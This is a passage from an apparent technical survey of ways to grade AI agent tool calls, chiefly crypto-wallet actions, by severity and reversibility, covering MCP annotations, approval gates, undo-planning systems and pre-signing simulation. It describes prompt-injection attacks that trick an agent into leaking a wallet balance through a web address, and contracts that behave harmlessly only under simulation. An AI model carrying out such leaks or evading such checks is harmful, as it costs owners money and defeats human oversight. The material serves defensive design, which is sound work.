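Recovery is harder at level 4 than at level 3, where a company may be able to stop or refund the payment. The levels also reflect who gives final approval. Coinbase's Wallet MCP returns a link for the user to approve, so it probably belongs at level 2, even though its send_calls tool can do almost anything once the user agrees.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have only kept pace with overall growth. Human raters agreed with the payment classification 83% of the time. Stein describes the servers in one place as able to execute payments and in another as having any tools for payments, so the count may include some that only display or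 request payments.

The instructions Stein gave Claude include an example very similar to call_contract. The base-mcp server connects agents to the Base blockchain. Its tools can check a balance, look up a transaction, estimate fees, send ether or tokens, deploy a contract and call a contract's functions. The example puts the server at level 4 for payments but classes the environment as constrained because the server offers "pre-defined blockchain operations".

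Neither label suits every tool on the server. Level 4 is reasonable for the generic tool, interact_contract, but too high for the balance check. The balance check is fairly described as "constrained", but that hardly fits interact_contract, which can apparently call any function of any contract on Base. Claude saw this example when it labelled the other servers, so it may well have classed other generic contract tools as constrained too.

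Stein acknowledges that three categories are becoming too coarse as action tools come to dominate. He suggests that future taxonomies might also classify actions by how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

### Labels from the tool's own developer

MCP also lets server developers label their tools. The standard has included four such labels, called annotations, since March 2025. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains what an agent's software might do with each one.

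| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible response if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
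| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check its output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a developer leaves out all four, the agent's software should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

For a wallet, idempotentHint is useful because repeating a payment pays the recipient twice. The agent that bought bitcoin a second time after a false report of failure made this kind of mistake.

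The destructive label fits less well. According to the Model Context Protocol reference documentation, a tool is non-destructive if it makes only additive changes. An honest developer might consider a first token approval additive, and so label it non-destructive, even if the approval is unlimited.

A dishonest developer can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification therefore requires an agent's software to treat such labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use software could make of a label it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling annotations "hints" and letting each application decide how much weight to give them. A read-only label could justify skipping a wallet owner's confirmation only if it came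 from a server the owner trusts, such as their own.

Few tools have informative labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. Of these tools, 74% had at least one annotation, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and had filled in all four fields on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one annotation fell to 53%.

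The destructive label also doesn't apply to read-only tools. Only 12.9% of tools had an applicable destructive or non-destructive label, and only 3.1% were labeled as potentially destructive. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census can't show how many labels were accurate.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, instead examined the code of 1,000 repositories sampled from the same registry, looking for tools that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that about 70% of these tools have neither a label marking them as destructive nor a confirmation step, although the sample is consistent with anything from 43% to 88%.

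Correct labels wouldn't have changed much. The researchers also studied 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP servers. In 39 of them, labeling a tool as destructive didn't affect whether the software asked for approval. It either asked anyway or didn't ask at all.

Applications could follow the cautious defaults more strictly and ask for human approval before running any tool that lacks a safe label. To estimate the effect, Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. The tool can currently run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. The stricter rule would reduce that to 5.4%.

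However, users would have to answer many unnecessary questions. The researchers' software had classified some tools as destructive that turned out to be harmless. The share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question about one of these tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Scores for real tool calls

All these labels describe what a tool could do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what agents actually asked their tools to do, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which customers use to build products on Claude.

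Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions from a person. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The percentage is low partly because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a single task can involve many file edits, each counted separately. A wallet agent makes fewer reversible calls, so its share of irreversible actions could be far higher.

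One group of calls, in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own, scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4.

The medical records are hard to fit into any ranking that puts reading at the bottom. Retrieving a record changes nothing, but showing it to the wrong person can do irreversible harm. Claude rated this kind of reading as twice as risky as trading.

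The trading score is surprisingly low. One possible reason is that the trades may have been simulated, since Anthropic could not tell whether anyone carried them out. If Claude could see from the conversation that an agent was trading with pretend money, a low score would have been correct.

Averaging could also hide dangerous calls. If 87 out of 100 calls scored 1 and the other 13 scored 10, the average would be

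(87 × 1 + 13 × 10) / 100 = 2.17,

which rounds to 2.2. Anthropic doesn't give the spread of scores within the group, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it contained many mildly risky trades or a few disastrous ones.

Claude also rated the calls one at a time. It could see the earlier conversation, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into a complete session. A single $20 trade is not very risky, but an agent that makes the same bad trade 500 times can lose $10,000.

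Some of the trades may have been low-risk. An agent that buys 100 USDC worth of ether at a fair price still has about 100 USDC in assets, whereas an agent that pays the wrong person loses everything it sent.

Finally, Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and treats the results as comparisons between actions, so a 2.2 doesn't correspond to a particular probability or amount of money. Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, which could exclude unusual and dangerous uses, and warns that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments. The low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely trade without supervision.

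### Tiers in official guidance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asks organisations to consider how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends partly on whether the agent can write as well as read, and on how easily someone could reverse its changes. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and its exposure to outside systems.

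The framework includes a case study of one set of tiers, though it doesn't impose any single set. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launching the agent, Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
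|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, subject to audits every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Correcting how data moves between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security and permission changes | Nothing |

Like the four-tier ranking for wallets, this one puts permission changes at the top. But Dayos lets the agent grant access requests, which also changes someone's permissions. The company may distinguish routine access from broader powers. If so, someone has to check what each request would grant to determine its tier, because the category "permissions" isn't enough.

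Dayos also treats a password reset as fully reversible. The reset itself is, but if the new password goes to an impostor, a second reset won't undo what the impostor has done with it. Token approvals have the same weakness. The case study reports annual software licence savings of $121,000 but no error rate, so it shows how a company can set up tiers, but not how well they work.

IMDA recommends human approval at important checkpoints, including before irreversible actions such as payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages. It also suggests letting users set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. In a separate example, it advises against using OpenClaw with its default settings in systems that handle financial transactions. Lobstar Wilde was running on OpenClaw when it gave away its tokens.

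Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, a guide for its staff and students, sorts whole AI systems into low, moderate and high risk tiers. Read-only actions and easy reversibility are signs of low risk, while the ability to do something irreversible is a sign of high risk. This separates a search assistant from an agent that changes contracts, but it doesn't help much within a wallet, because any agent that can send a final blockchain payment would meet the test for high risk, whether its limit was $5 or $5 million. Stanford's separate list of actions that need human approval is more specific and includes spending, permission changes and deletions.

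### One label for a generic tool

Sorting tools by type of effect takes little work. The owner labels each tool once, an auditor can check the whole list in a few minutes, and ordinary software can enforce the labels without calling a model. If the owner chooses the labels, instructions planted in a web page can't change them. Sorting this way is a good start for narrow tools such as `get_portfolio` and `send`, although a single label for `send` has to cover both a one-dollar gift and a transfer of the entire balance.

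Assigning a whole tool to one tier doesn't work for call_contract. Suppose an agent uses it 100 times in a day, for 95 balance and price checks, four swaps of 20 USDC each and one unlimited approval. If the owner labels the tool as a read, nobody reviews the approval. In the top tier, all 100 calls need a person's review, including the 95 checks that couldn't have changed anything, and the reviewer may well have stopped reading closely by the time the approval appears. A middle tier can interrupt harmless reads and still treat the approval like a small payment.

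Fixed labels also don't account for what else the agent can do. The Model Context Protocol post gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on the other tools in the session. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning that an attacker can trick an agent into sending out private data if the agent can read that data, see untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Similarly, get_portfolio is harmless on its own, but an agent that can also post messages might reveal to a thief which wallet is worth attacking.

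A developer can reduce the problem by splitting read calls out of the generic tool. Read calls need no signature, so a read_contract tool can work without access to the wallet's key. It can't move money even if an attacker chooses its arguments. In the example above, this would leave only five calls to review.

The swaps could then have their own tool, restricted to one exchange and a maximum amount. The generic tool would remain for unusual calls and could stay in the top tier, where one request a day is bearable. But the developer would have to maintain more tools, and an agent that often tries new contracts would still use the generic one a lot.

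A tool's label could instead change with each call. One question in the charter of a Model Context Protocol interest group is whether the standard should support annotations computed at runtime. A server could then mark call_contract as read-only when it calls balanceOf and destructive when it calls approve. The agent's software would still have to trust the server's label, and the server would have to decode the arguments correctly, including any calls inside a batch.

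## Grading actions by whether they can be undone

An owner can also rank an agent's actions by how someone would repair a mistake. Two systems published in late 2026 do this before a tool runs. Reversibility Classes puts each call into one of five classes, while POLAR searches for a series of calls that would reverse the change and scores that series. Both draw on older research about when an action is reversible.

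### Reversible actions in planning theory

In automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible if some sequence of actions, called a reverse plan, leads back to exactly the state before the action.

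Whether a reverse plan works can depend on the starting state. Suppose an agent approves a spender for 100 USDC. Setting the allowance to zero restores the old state if the earlier allowance was zero, but not if it was 50. The definition also assumes that nothing happens between the action and the reverse plan, but on a blockchain the spender may take the tokens before the agent resets the allowance.

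Developers can also penalize irreversible effects during an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty for side effects from the reward. The simplest version of the penalty is 0 if the agent could still get back to a chosen baseline state and 1 if it couldn't, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase.

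Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many states the agent can no longer reach:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every state s. In the simplest case, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Two vases, each intact or broken, have four possible states. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one state, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

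The penalty grows with the number of states lost, not the value lost, so an agent is penalized as much for breaking a cheap vase as for breaking a priceless one. The tests used tiny grid worlds, but Ethereum has too many possible states to list.

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten.

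### Five classes from R0 to R4

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses written records of what each tool can do, so its software doesn't have to search for a reverse plan. The examples in this table come from the paper's tool registry, and several involve Git, which tracks versions of code.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Listing the code changes that are ready to save |
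| R1, restorable | The agent's side can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user | Saving a new version of the code (a commit) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, credentials and availability also belong here | Ask each time | Clearing the list of changes that are ready to save |
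| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act alone | Changing rows in a database |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The software's default gate is simpler than the suggested policy. It requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and leaves R0 and R1 to the application's existing permissions.

A call belongs in R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible for the call can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

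A blockchain payment meets only the recording condition. The ledger preserves every earlier balance, but the sender cannot restore them, and anyone can see the new balance. A strict reading of the condition about outsiders would exclude every confirmed transaction on a public chain from R1. But when outsiders learn of a change only incidentally, as with an automatic notification, Waghmare and Sufi consider whether the change itself is recoverable. They place a call in R4 if its purpose is to deliver content to outsiders. They acknowledge that the line between these two cases needs clearer guidance.

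Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect. Rules can then move particular calls to a lower class based on their arguments, and the software applies the first rule that matches. For example, a call to a file-editing tool can get a lower class when the agent asks only for a preview. If an argument is missing or no rule covers it, the call keeps the tool's starting class.

A rule of this kind has to check for a specific safe form, because the absence of an alarming word is weak evidence that an action is safe. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, may also run a function that changes data.

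A tool with no record and no trusted MCP label goes into R4. This is a sensible starting point for a generic tool such as call_contract. Every call would need approval unless a rule covered that contract and function. For example, a rule might cover a balance check.

An owner can also lower a call's class by arranging to save the earlier state first. If the software doesn't receive confirmation of the copy before the call runs, the call goes back to its usual class. This works quite well for a private file but doesn't help with a payment, since a copy of the old balance won't bring the money back.

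### How reliable the labels are

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It places 333 of them in R0 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class, so R4 contains more than half of the 203 tools that can change something. AI helped draft the labels, which are still drafts.

Waghmare and Sufi translated developers' MCP labels for 481 of these tools into their own classes. For 118 tools, the resulting class differed from the registry's. It was stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. Developers had labeled ten of the registry's R4 tools as read-only. No combination of MCP labels translates into R2, because the standard has no way to express that someone could compensate for a mistake.

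If the gate used the MCP labels, 20 tools that need approval under the registry would run without approval, and 41 others would start to need it. These differences don't show which labels are right. To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools and rated 148, leaving out two Stripe payment tools for lack of evidence about how they work. The new ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six.

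Most of the agreement was at the two ends of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. They put the other 30 in stricter classes, including five in R4. This is worrying because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking.

The overall match rate of 51% is low partly because the review included every R1 and R2 tool. If the sample had the same mix of classes as the registry, the rate would have been about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy. Sufi, one of the two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

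The software also passed all 738 checks of its argument rules. But Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows only that the software follows them.

### Why a read can need approval

Waghmare and Sufi estimated what the classes would do in practice using 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They worked out which of the recorded calls each policy would have paused, without running the agents again. About half of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read during office, banking and travel tasks. The rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

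The attacker's goal was met in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions, and the researchers could link 29 of those 47 to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

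Once the agent has read any data, the session guard assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the owner has approved the destination in advance.

Visiting a web page is one of these calls. To fetch a page, the agent sends the page's address to the site, and that address can contain information. An attacker might plant an instruction that tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's site and add the user's wallet balance to the end of the address. The agent would seem to be only reading, but the attacker would learn the balance, and nobody could undo the disclosure.

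The guard paused 11 more attack actions than the rule about writes because it treated web visits as possible leaks. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reads, the total fell back to 18. All 11 come from AgentDojo's tasks in the workplace chat service Slack, where the guard paused all 14 attack actions and the rule about writes paused three. The list of approved destinations was empty during the replay, so any web visit after a read needed approval, whether or not it was part of an attack.

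The guard produced only nine more approval requests than the rule about writes, an increase of 0.5%. But most of the harmless runs were customer service tasks, in which the two policies produced the same number of requests. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, requests rose 38%, from 34 to 47. The increase for a wallet agent that looks up prices and documentation all day might well be closer to the Slack figure.

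Both policies would interrupt people often. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request. The 29 out of 29 is not a prevention rate, because it leaves out 18 successful attacks and a user can approve a malicious request.

### POLAR and the weakest step

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to planning theory. Before an agent changes anything, its software searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. The search uses the current state, such as the bookings in an airline's database, and a set of hand-written relations between tools. Whoever writes a relation gives it a weight, w, between 0 and 1, to show how confident they are in it.

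| Relation | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | w | Turning a setting on, then off |
| The call is reversible under a condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a booking |
| Another call compensates, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
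| The call has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

A sequence's score is the lowest score of any step in it. In the main experiments, POLAR refused a change if it could not find a complete undo sequence or if the score was below 0.80.

Suppose an agent plans to add a bag to a booking and then move the passenger to a different flight. The booking still allows changes to bags, and that relation has a weight of 0.99, so the bag step scores 0.99. Moving the passenger back would cost something. With a weight of 0.90 and a loss of 0.05, the flight step scores

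0.90 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855.

The plan's score is min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, so POLAR allows it. If the loss were 0.20, the flight step would score 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and POLAR would reject the plan. If the plan also included emailing a certificate, its score would be zero, however easy the other steps were to undo. The weights in this example are invented, but the scores 0.99 and 0.855 both came up in the experiments.

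Taking the minimum score keeps many harmless steps from masking an irreversible one, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten flight changes that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, even though undoing them would mean paying ten times. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed. It doesn't run the undo sequence to see whether it works.

The choice of threshold also matters a great deal. In one set of logged airline decisions, all had an undo sequence that scored at least 0.50, 37% had one that scored at least 0.80, and 18% had one that scored at least 0.85.

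Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the three customer service domains of τ²-bench. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, both with and without POLAR. The table gives the change in the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
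| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models all did better on airline tasks, while the two strongest did worse on those and much worse on retail tasks. gpt-oss-120B averaged 0.455 on retail tasks without POLAR and lost more than half of that score with it.

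The retail losses probably occur because POLAR refuses returns and exchanges even when the customer has asked for one. It treats both as effects outside the system, which score zero. It blocked gpt-oss-120B's attempts to return delivered items 150 times.

The airline gains don't show that searching for an undo sequence is any better than blocking nearly every change. Kang and colleagues also tried a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version refused almost every change. It still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Presumably the weaker models made so many wrong changes that doing nothing was often better.

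The task score doesn't measure safety, either. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, and nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. The software can also ask the user for consent when it finds no good undo sequence. This seems more practical for a wallet, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable results for that version.

Neither system's published tests involve blockchain tools. Kang and colleagues used only the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and Waghmare and Sufi describe tests on files, databases, browsers and the recorded benchmark runs. POLAR would be especially hard to adapt because someone would have to write relations for every contract function an agent might call. Upgrading a contract could then make those relations wrong without changing the contract's address.

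### When the user changes the request

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), published in April, uses a simpler scheme. Its four classes are idempotent (here meaning the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. The paper gives a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action.

There is no equivalent of R3, the class for recovery that depends on someone else. That is a real loss for blockchain payments.

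Zhai and colleagues studied what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working on it. If the agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new request, someone has to compensate for it. If the conflicting step is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. A better model can't remove these problems after the fact. Developers can reduce them by adding ways to cancel, or by having the agent leave irreversible steps until last. For example, a wallet agent could finish its research and price checks before it asks for a signature.

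When a new request arrives, their software goes back only as far as the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with it. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this partial rollback scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and a full restart scored 3.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. The partial rollback discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

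Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. A wallet with nine read tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9. They infer that at least 10% of such an agent's actions should carry unavoidable costs, but this would follow only if the agent used all its tools equally often. If it checked prices 99 times for every payment, only 1% of its actions would be payments.

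### Undoing a change without erasing later work

An undo can work as intended and still destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's edit to a file after a colleague had changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

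In Git, the usual undo command removed a colleague's later version from the branch and left the agent's earlier one in place.

In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted that person's row. A check that only compared the database before and after would count this as a perfect recovery.

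Undoing a token approval could also override a later decision by the owner. For example, an agent might raise an allowance from 100 USDC to 500, and the owner might lower it to 300 before the undo writes back 100. Safer software would first check that the allowance was still 500, and ask the owner if it wasn't.

### Compensation and restoration

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), a paper on a related database problem, proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones. If the series can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps.

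Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain why compensating for a transaction may not restore the original state. Compensation is meant to leave other people's later work intact where possible. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop, which may give store credit instead of a refund. The shop may already have ordered a replacement from its supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and it has to decide whether to reverse those steps too.

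A refund on a blockchain is compensation in this sense. If an agent pays 100 USDC to the wrong person and the recipient sends it back, the owner has the money again, minus fees. But both payments stay on the public ledger, and the owner can't use the 100 USDC until it comes back. If a bill is due before then, the owner may also have to pay a penalty.

For an action to be R2, there must be a known way to undo it at a limited cost. A payment doesn't qualify if getting it back depends on a stranger choosing to refund it. A contract that held the payment and let the sender cancel within a day for a fixed fee would come much closer.

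*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that extend their own abilities, has a separate category for effects where the software can restore the agent's state but outsiders may already have seen the result. Similarly, an agent could delete its record of a payment, but the recipient would still have the money.

### Reversibility and severity

A ranking based only on whether someone can undo an action would put a one-cent payment to the wrong address above an agent shutting down an exchange's servers for a day. The payment is irreversible but hardly matters. Engineers can turn the servers back on, but customers may lose millions because they couldn't trade during the outage.

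Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace severity, authorisation or limits, but the suggested policies still lead to some odd results. If payments were in R4, an agent that pays a cent for each web request would need a person's approval for every payment, just as it would to transfer the whole balance. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes, reversible and irreversible, and puts every on-chain transaction in the irreversible one. This is a reasonable warning to developers, but it doesn't help an owner decide which transactions to review first.

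Other rankings consider more than reversibility. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the results of attacks on agents from L0 to L6. An irreversible action that affects only the user is L3. An action that reaches someone else is L4, and one that gives someone new access is L5, even if the user could revoke that access a minute later. L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions. This order suits token approvals, but the scale ignores amounts, so an allowance of one dollar gets the same grade as an unlimited one.

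*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence. Moving funds is class 9. Changing permissions and infrastructure is class 11, and creating other agents or giving them credentials is class 12 because it can multiply the effects of a mistake.

*L3M* grades a tool by the least reversible thing it can do, but can put the tool in a lower tier if the effect is bounded in advance. By that reasoning, a payment tool that could never spend more than a dollar in total might run without supervision, even though its payments are irreversible.

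## Assigning a severity tier to a single contract call

A single severity label for call_contract covers too many kinds of call, and ranking by reversibility alone gives a one-cent payment the same severity as the loss of a whole wallet. Software can avoid both problems by rating each call just before the wallet signs it. Most steps in the procedure below come from published systems, but the way they are combined, the tiers, and the dollar limits are illustrative.

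### From the tool call to a tier

1. Identify the chain and the contract. The same address can have different code on different chains, and a proxy's code is at a second address, so the software has to look up both. It then checks whether the owner trusts the contract. Ghosh's guard, for example, has a list of trusted spenders consisting of three exchange pools and a vault.
2. Decode the function and its arguments, including any calls inside a batch. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier also takes arguments into account.
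3. Simulate the call on a copy of the current chain state. Ghosh's guard does this before signing, as does the agent framework of Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainClaw*.
4. List the effects. These are changes in balances, allowances that remain afterwards, changes of ownership and payments to new recipients. Ghosh's guard extracts nearly the same list, but compares recipients with a list of approved payees.
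5. Rate each effect. The measure used here, the amount of money that will probably never come back, is from Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*. The boundaries between tiers are invented.
6. Let the worst effect set the tier. Waghmare and Sufi choose among their five classes in the same way. Payments need one extra step, because a batch of 30 payments of $20 should count as $600, not as 30 small effects.
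7. Use the top tier if the software can't decode or simulate the call. Waghmare and Sufi put unrecognised calls in their highest class. Mohammadi is slightly more lenient and charges an unrecognised effect at the rate of the most expensive class that it might belong to.

Some wallet companies already give similar advice about the last step. Portal, which makes wallet software, tells developers to treat a transaction as unverified rather than safe if its security scan ends in an error or returns no verdict. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX instructs agents to run a scan before any call with custom calldata.

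A simulation that can't run is different from one that runs and predicts a revert. A predicted revert means the call would probably fail on the chain too, so the software can return the error to the agent without involving a person. In OKX's instructions for sending tokens, for example, the agent responds to a failed simulation by showing the error message and not broadcasting the payment.

### What goes into a simulation

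Ghosh's guard simulates a call by saving a snapshot of a local copy of the chain, running the call from the agent's wallet, reading the effects and restoring the snapshot. The whole check, including the policy decision, took a median of 0.16 seconds in tests, although the copy was on the same machine and a remote one would be slower.

The inputs are mostly the fields of the transaction. Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1*, a specification for simulation requests, lists the sender, the recipient, the amount of ether, the calldata and the gas limit. The request also includes the block whose state the simulation starts from, normally the latest.

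Alchemy's *Asset Changes* gives an example in which a wallet sends 1 USDC, using the same kind of calldata as the payment to Alice. The service reports a transfer of 1 USDC, 26,917 units of gas and no error. A person can check this result much more easily than the calldata.

A simulation needs no signature, so software can simulate a call from any address, including one whose key it doesn't have. This helps show what an approval puts at risk. Ethereum's simulation method can run several calls in a row, each starting from the state the previous one left, so the software could simulate an unlimited approval and then the spender collecting the money. The second result would show all the wallet's USDC leaving.

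Simulators differ in what they report. Token contracts log their transfers, but a plain transfer of ether leaves no such log, so Ethereum's specification includes an option to add one. According to Tenderly's *eth_simulateV1*, the company's version doesn't support that option. Software that reads only the logs might miss ether leaving the wallet, so comparing balances before and after the call is safer. Tenderly's version also doesn't enforce the rules about nonces, balances and fees, so a call could succeed in simulation and fail on the chain.

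A malicious contract can also check whether it is running in a simulation. Contract code can read details of the current block, such as its time and the address that receives its fees. If a simulator fills these in with recognisable placeholder values, the contract can do nothing harmful in the simulation and then steal the money in the real transaction.

Even an accurate simulation can go out of date when the blockchain's state changes, and people can ignore it. MetaMask's *Security alerts* warns that simulations aren't guaranteed to detect every threat, and that users can still confirm a transaction after seeing a warning.

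### Putting a dollar figure on permanent loss

Mohammadi's measure can be written as

permanent loss = amount exposed × share not recoverable.

In Mohammadi's simulated company, AI agents buy supplies, and the company recovers an average of 75% of the value of a purchase it regrets. It therefore loses an average of $3,750 (25%) on a $15,000 purchase it regrets. Because the loss is sometimes larger, the system charges 52% of the price, or $7,800, which covers the loss in 95% of cases.

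The simulation also shows that setting charges too low is worse than setting them too high. When the charges were half of what they should have been, the company exceeded its risk limit in 32% of runs, and the system raised no alarm. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which a manager would notice immediately. Guesses about recovery should therefore be pessimistic.

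Nobody has measured what share of AI agents' mistaken blockchain payments people recover. The sensible default is to assume none, so the permanent loss is the full amount exposed. A lower estimate of the loss makes sense if a contract guarantees a refund or the payee has a good record of returning mistaken payments.

These are the invented tiers for a wallet with $10,000.

| Tier | Permanent loss if the call is a mistake |
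|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the call changes nothing on the chain |
| 1 | Up to $20 |
| 2 | More than $20 and up to $500 |
| 3 | More than $500 and up to $2,500 |
| 4 | More than $2,500, or no known maximum. Also calls that give away control and calls that the software can't decode or simulate |

Suppose the wallet holds 6,000 USDC and $2,000 in ether, and owns a vault contract with another $2,000 in it. The table leaves out network fees.

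| Call | Amount exposed | Share not recoverable | Permanent loss | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a balance | $0 | None | $0 | 0 | Nothing changes |
| Pay $5 to a known payee | $5 | 0.5 | $2.50 | 1 | The payee has returned mistaken payments before |
| Pay $5 to a new address | $5 | 1 | $5 | 2 | The amount belongs in tier 1, but a new recipient adds one tier |
| Swap 1,000 USDC for at least $990 in ether | $10 | 1 | $10 | 1 | A known exchange enforces the minimum |
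| Approve a spender for $100 | $100 | 1 | $100 | 2 | The spender can take at most $100 |
| Approve a spender for unlimited USDC | $6,000 today | 1 | $6,000 or more | 4 | The spender can also take later deposits |
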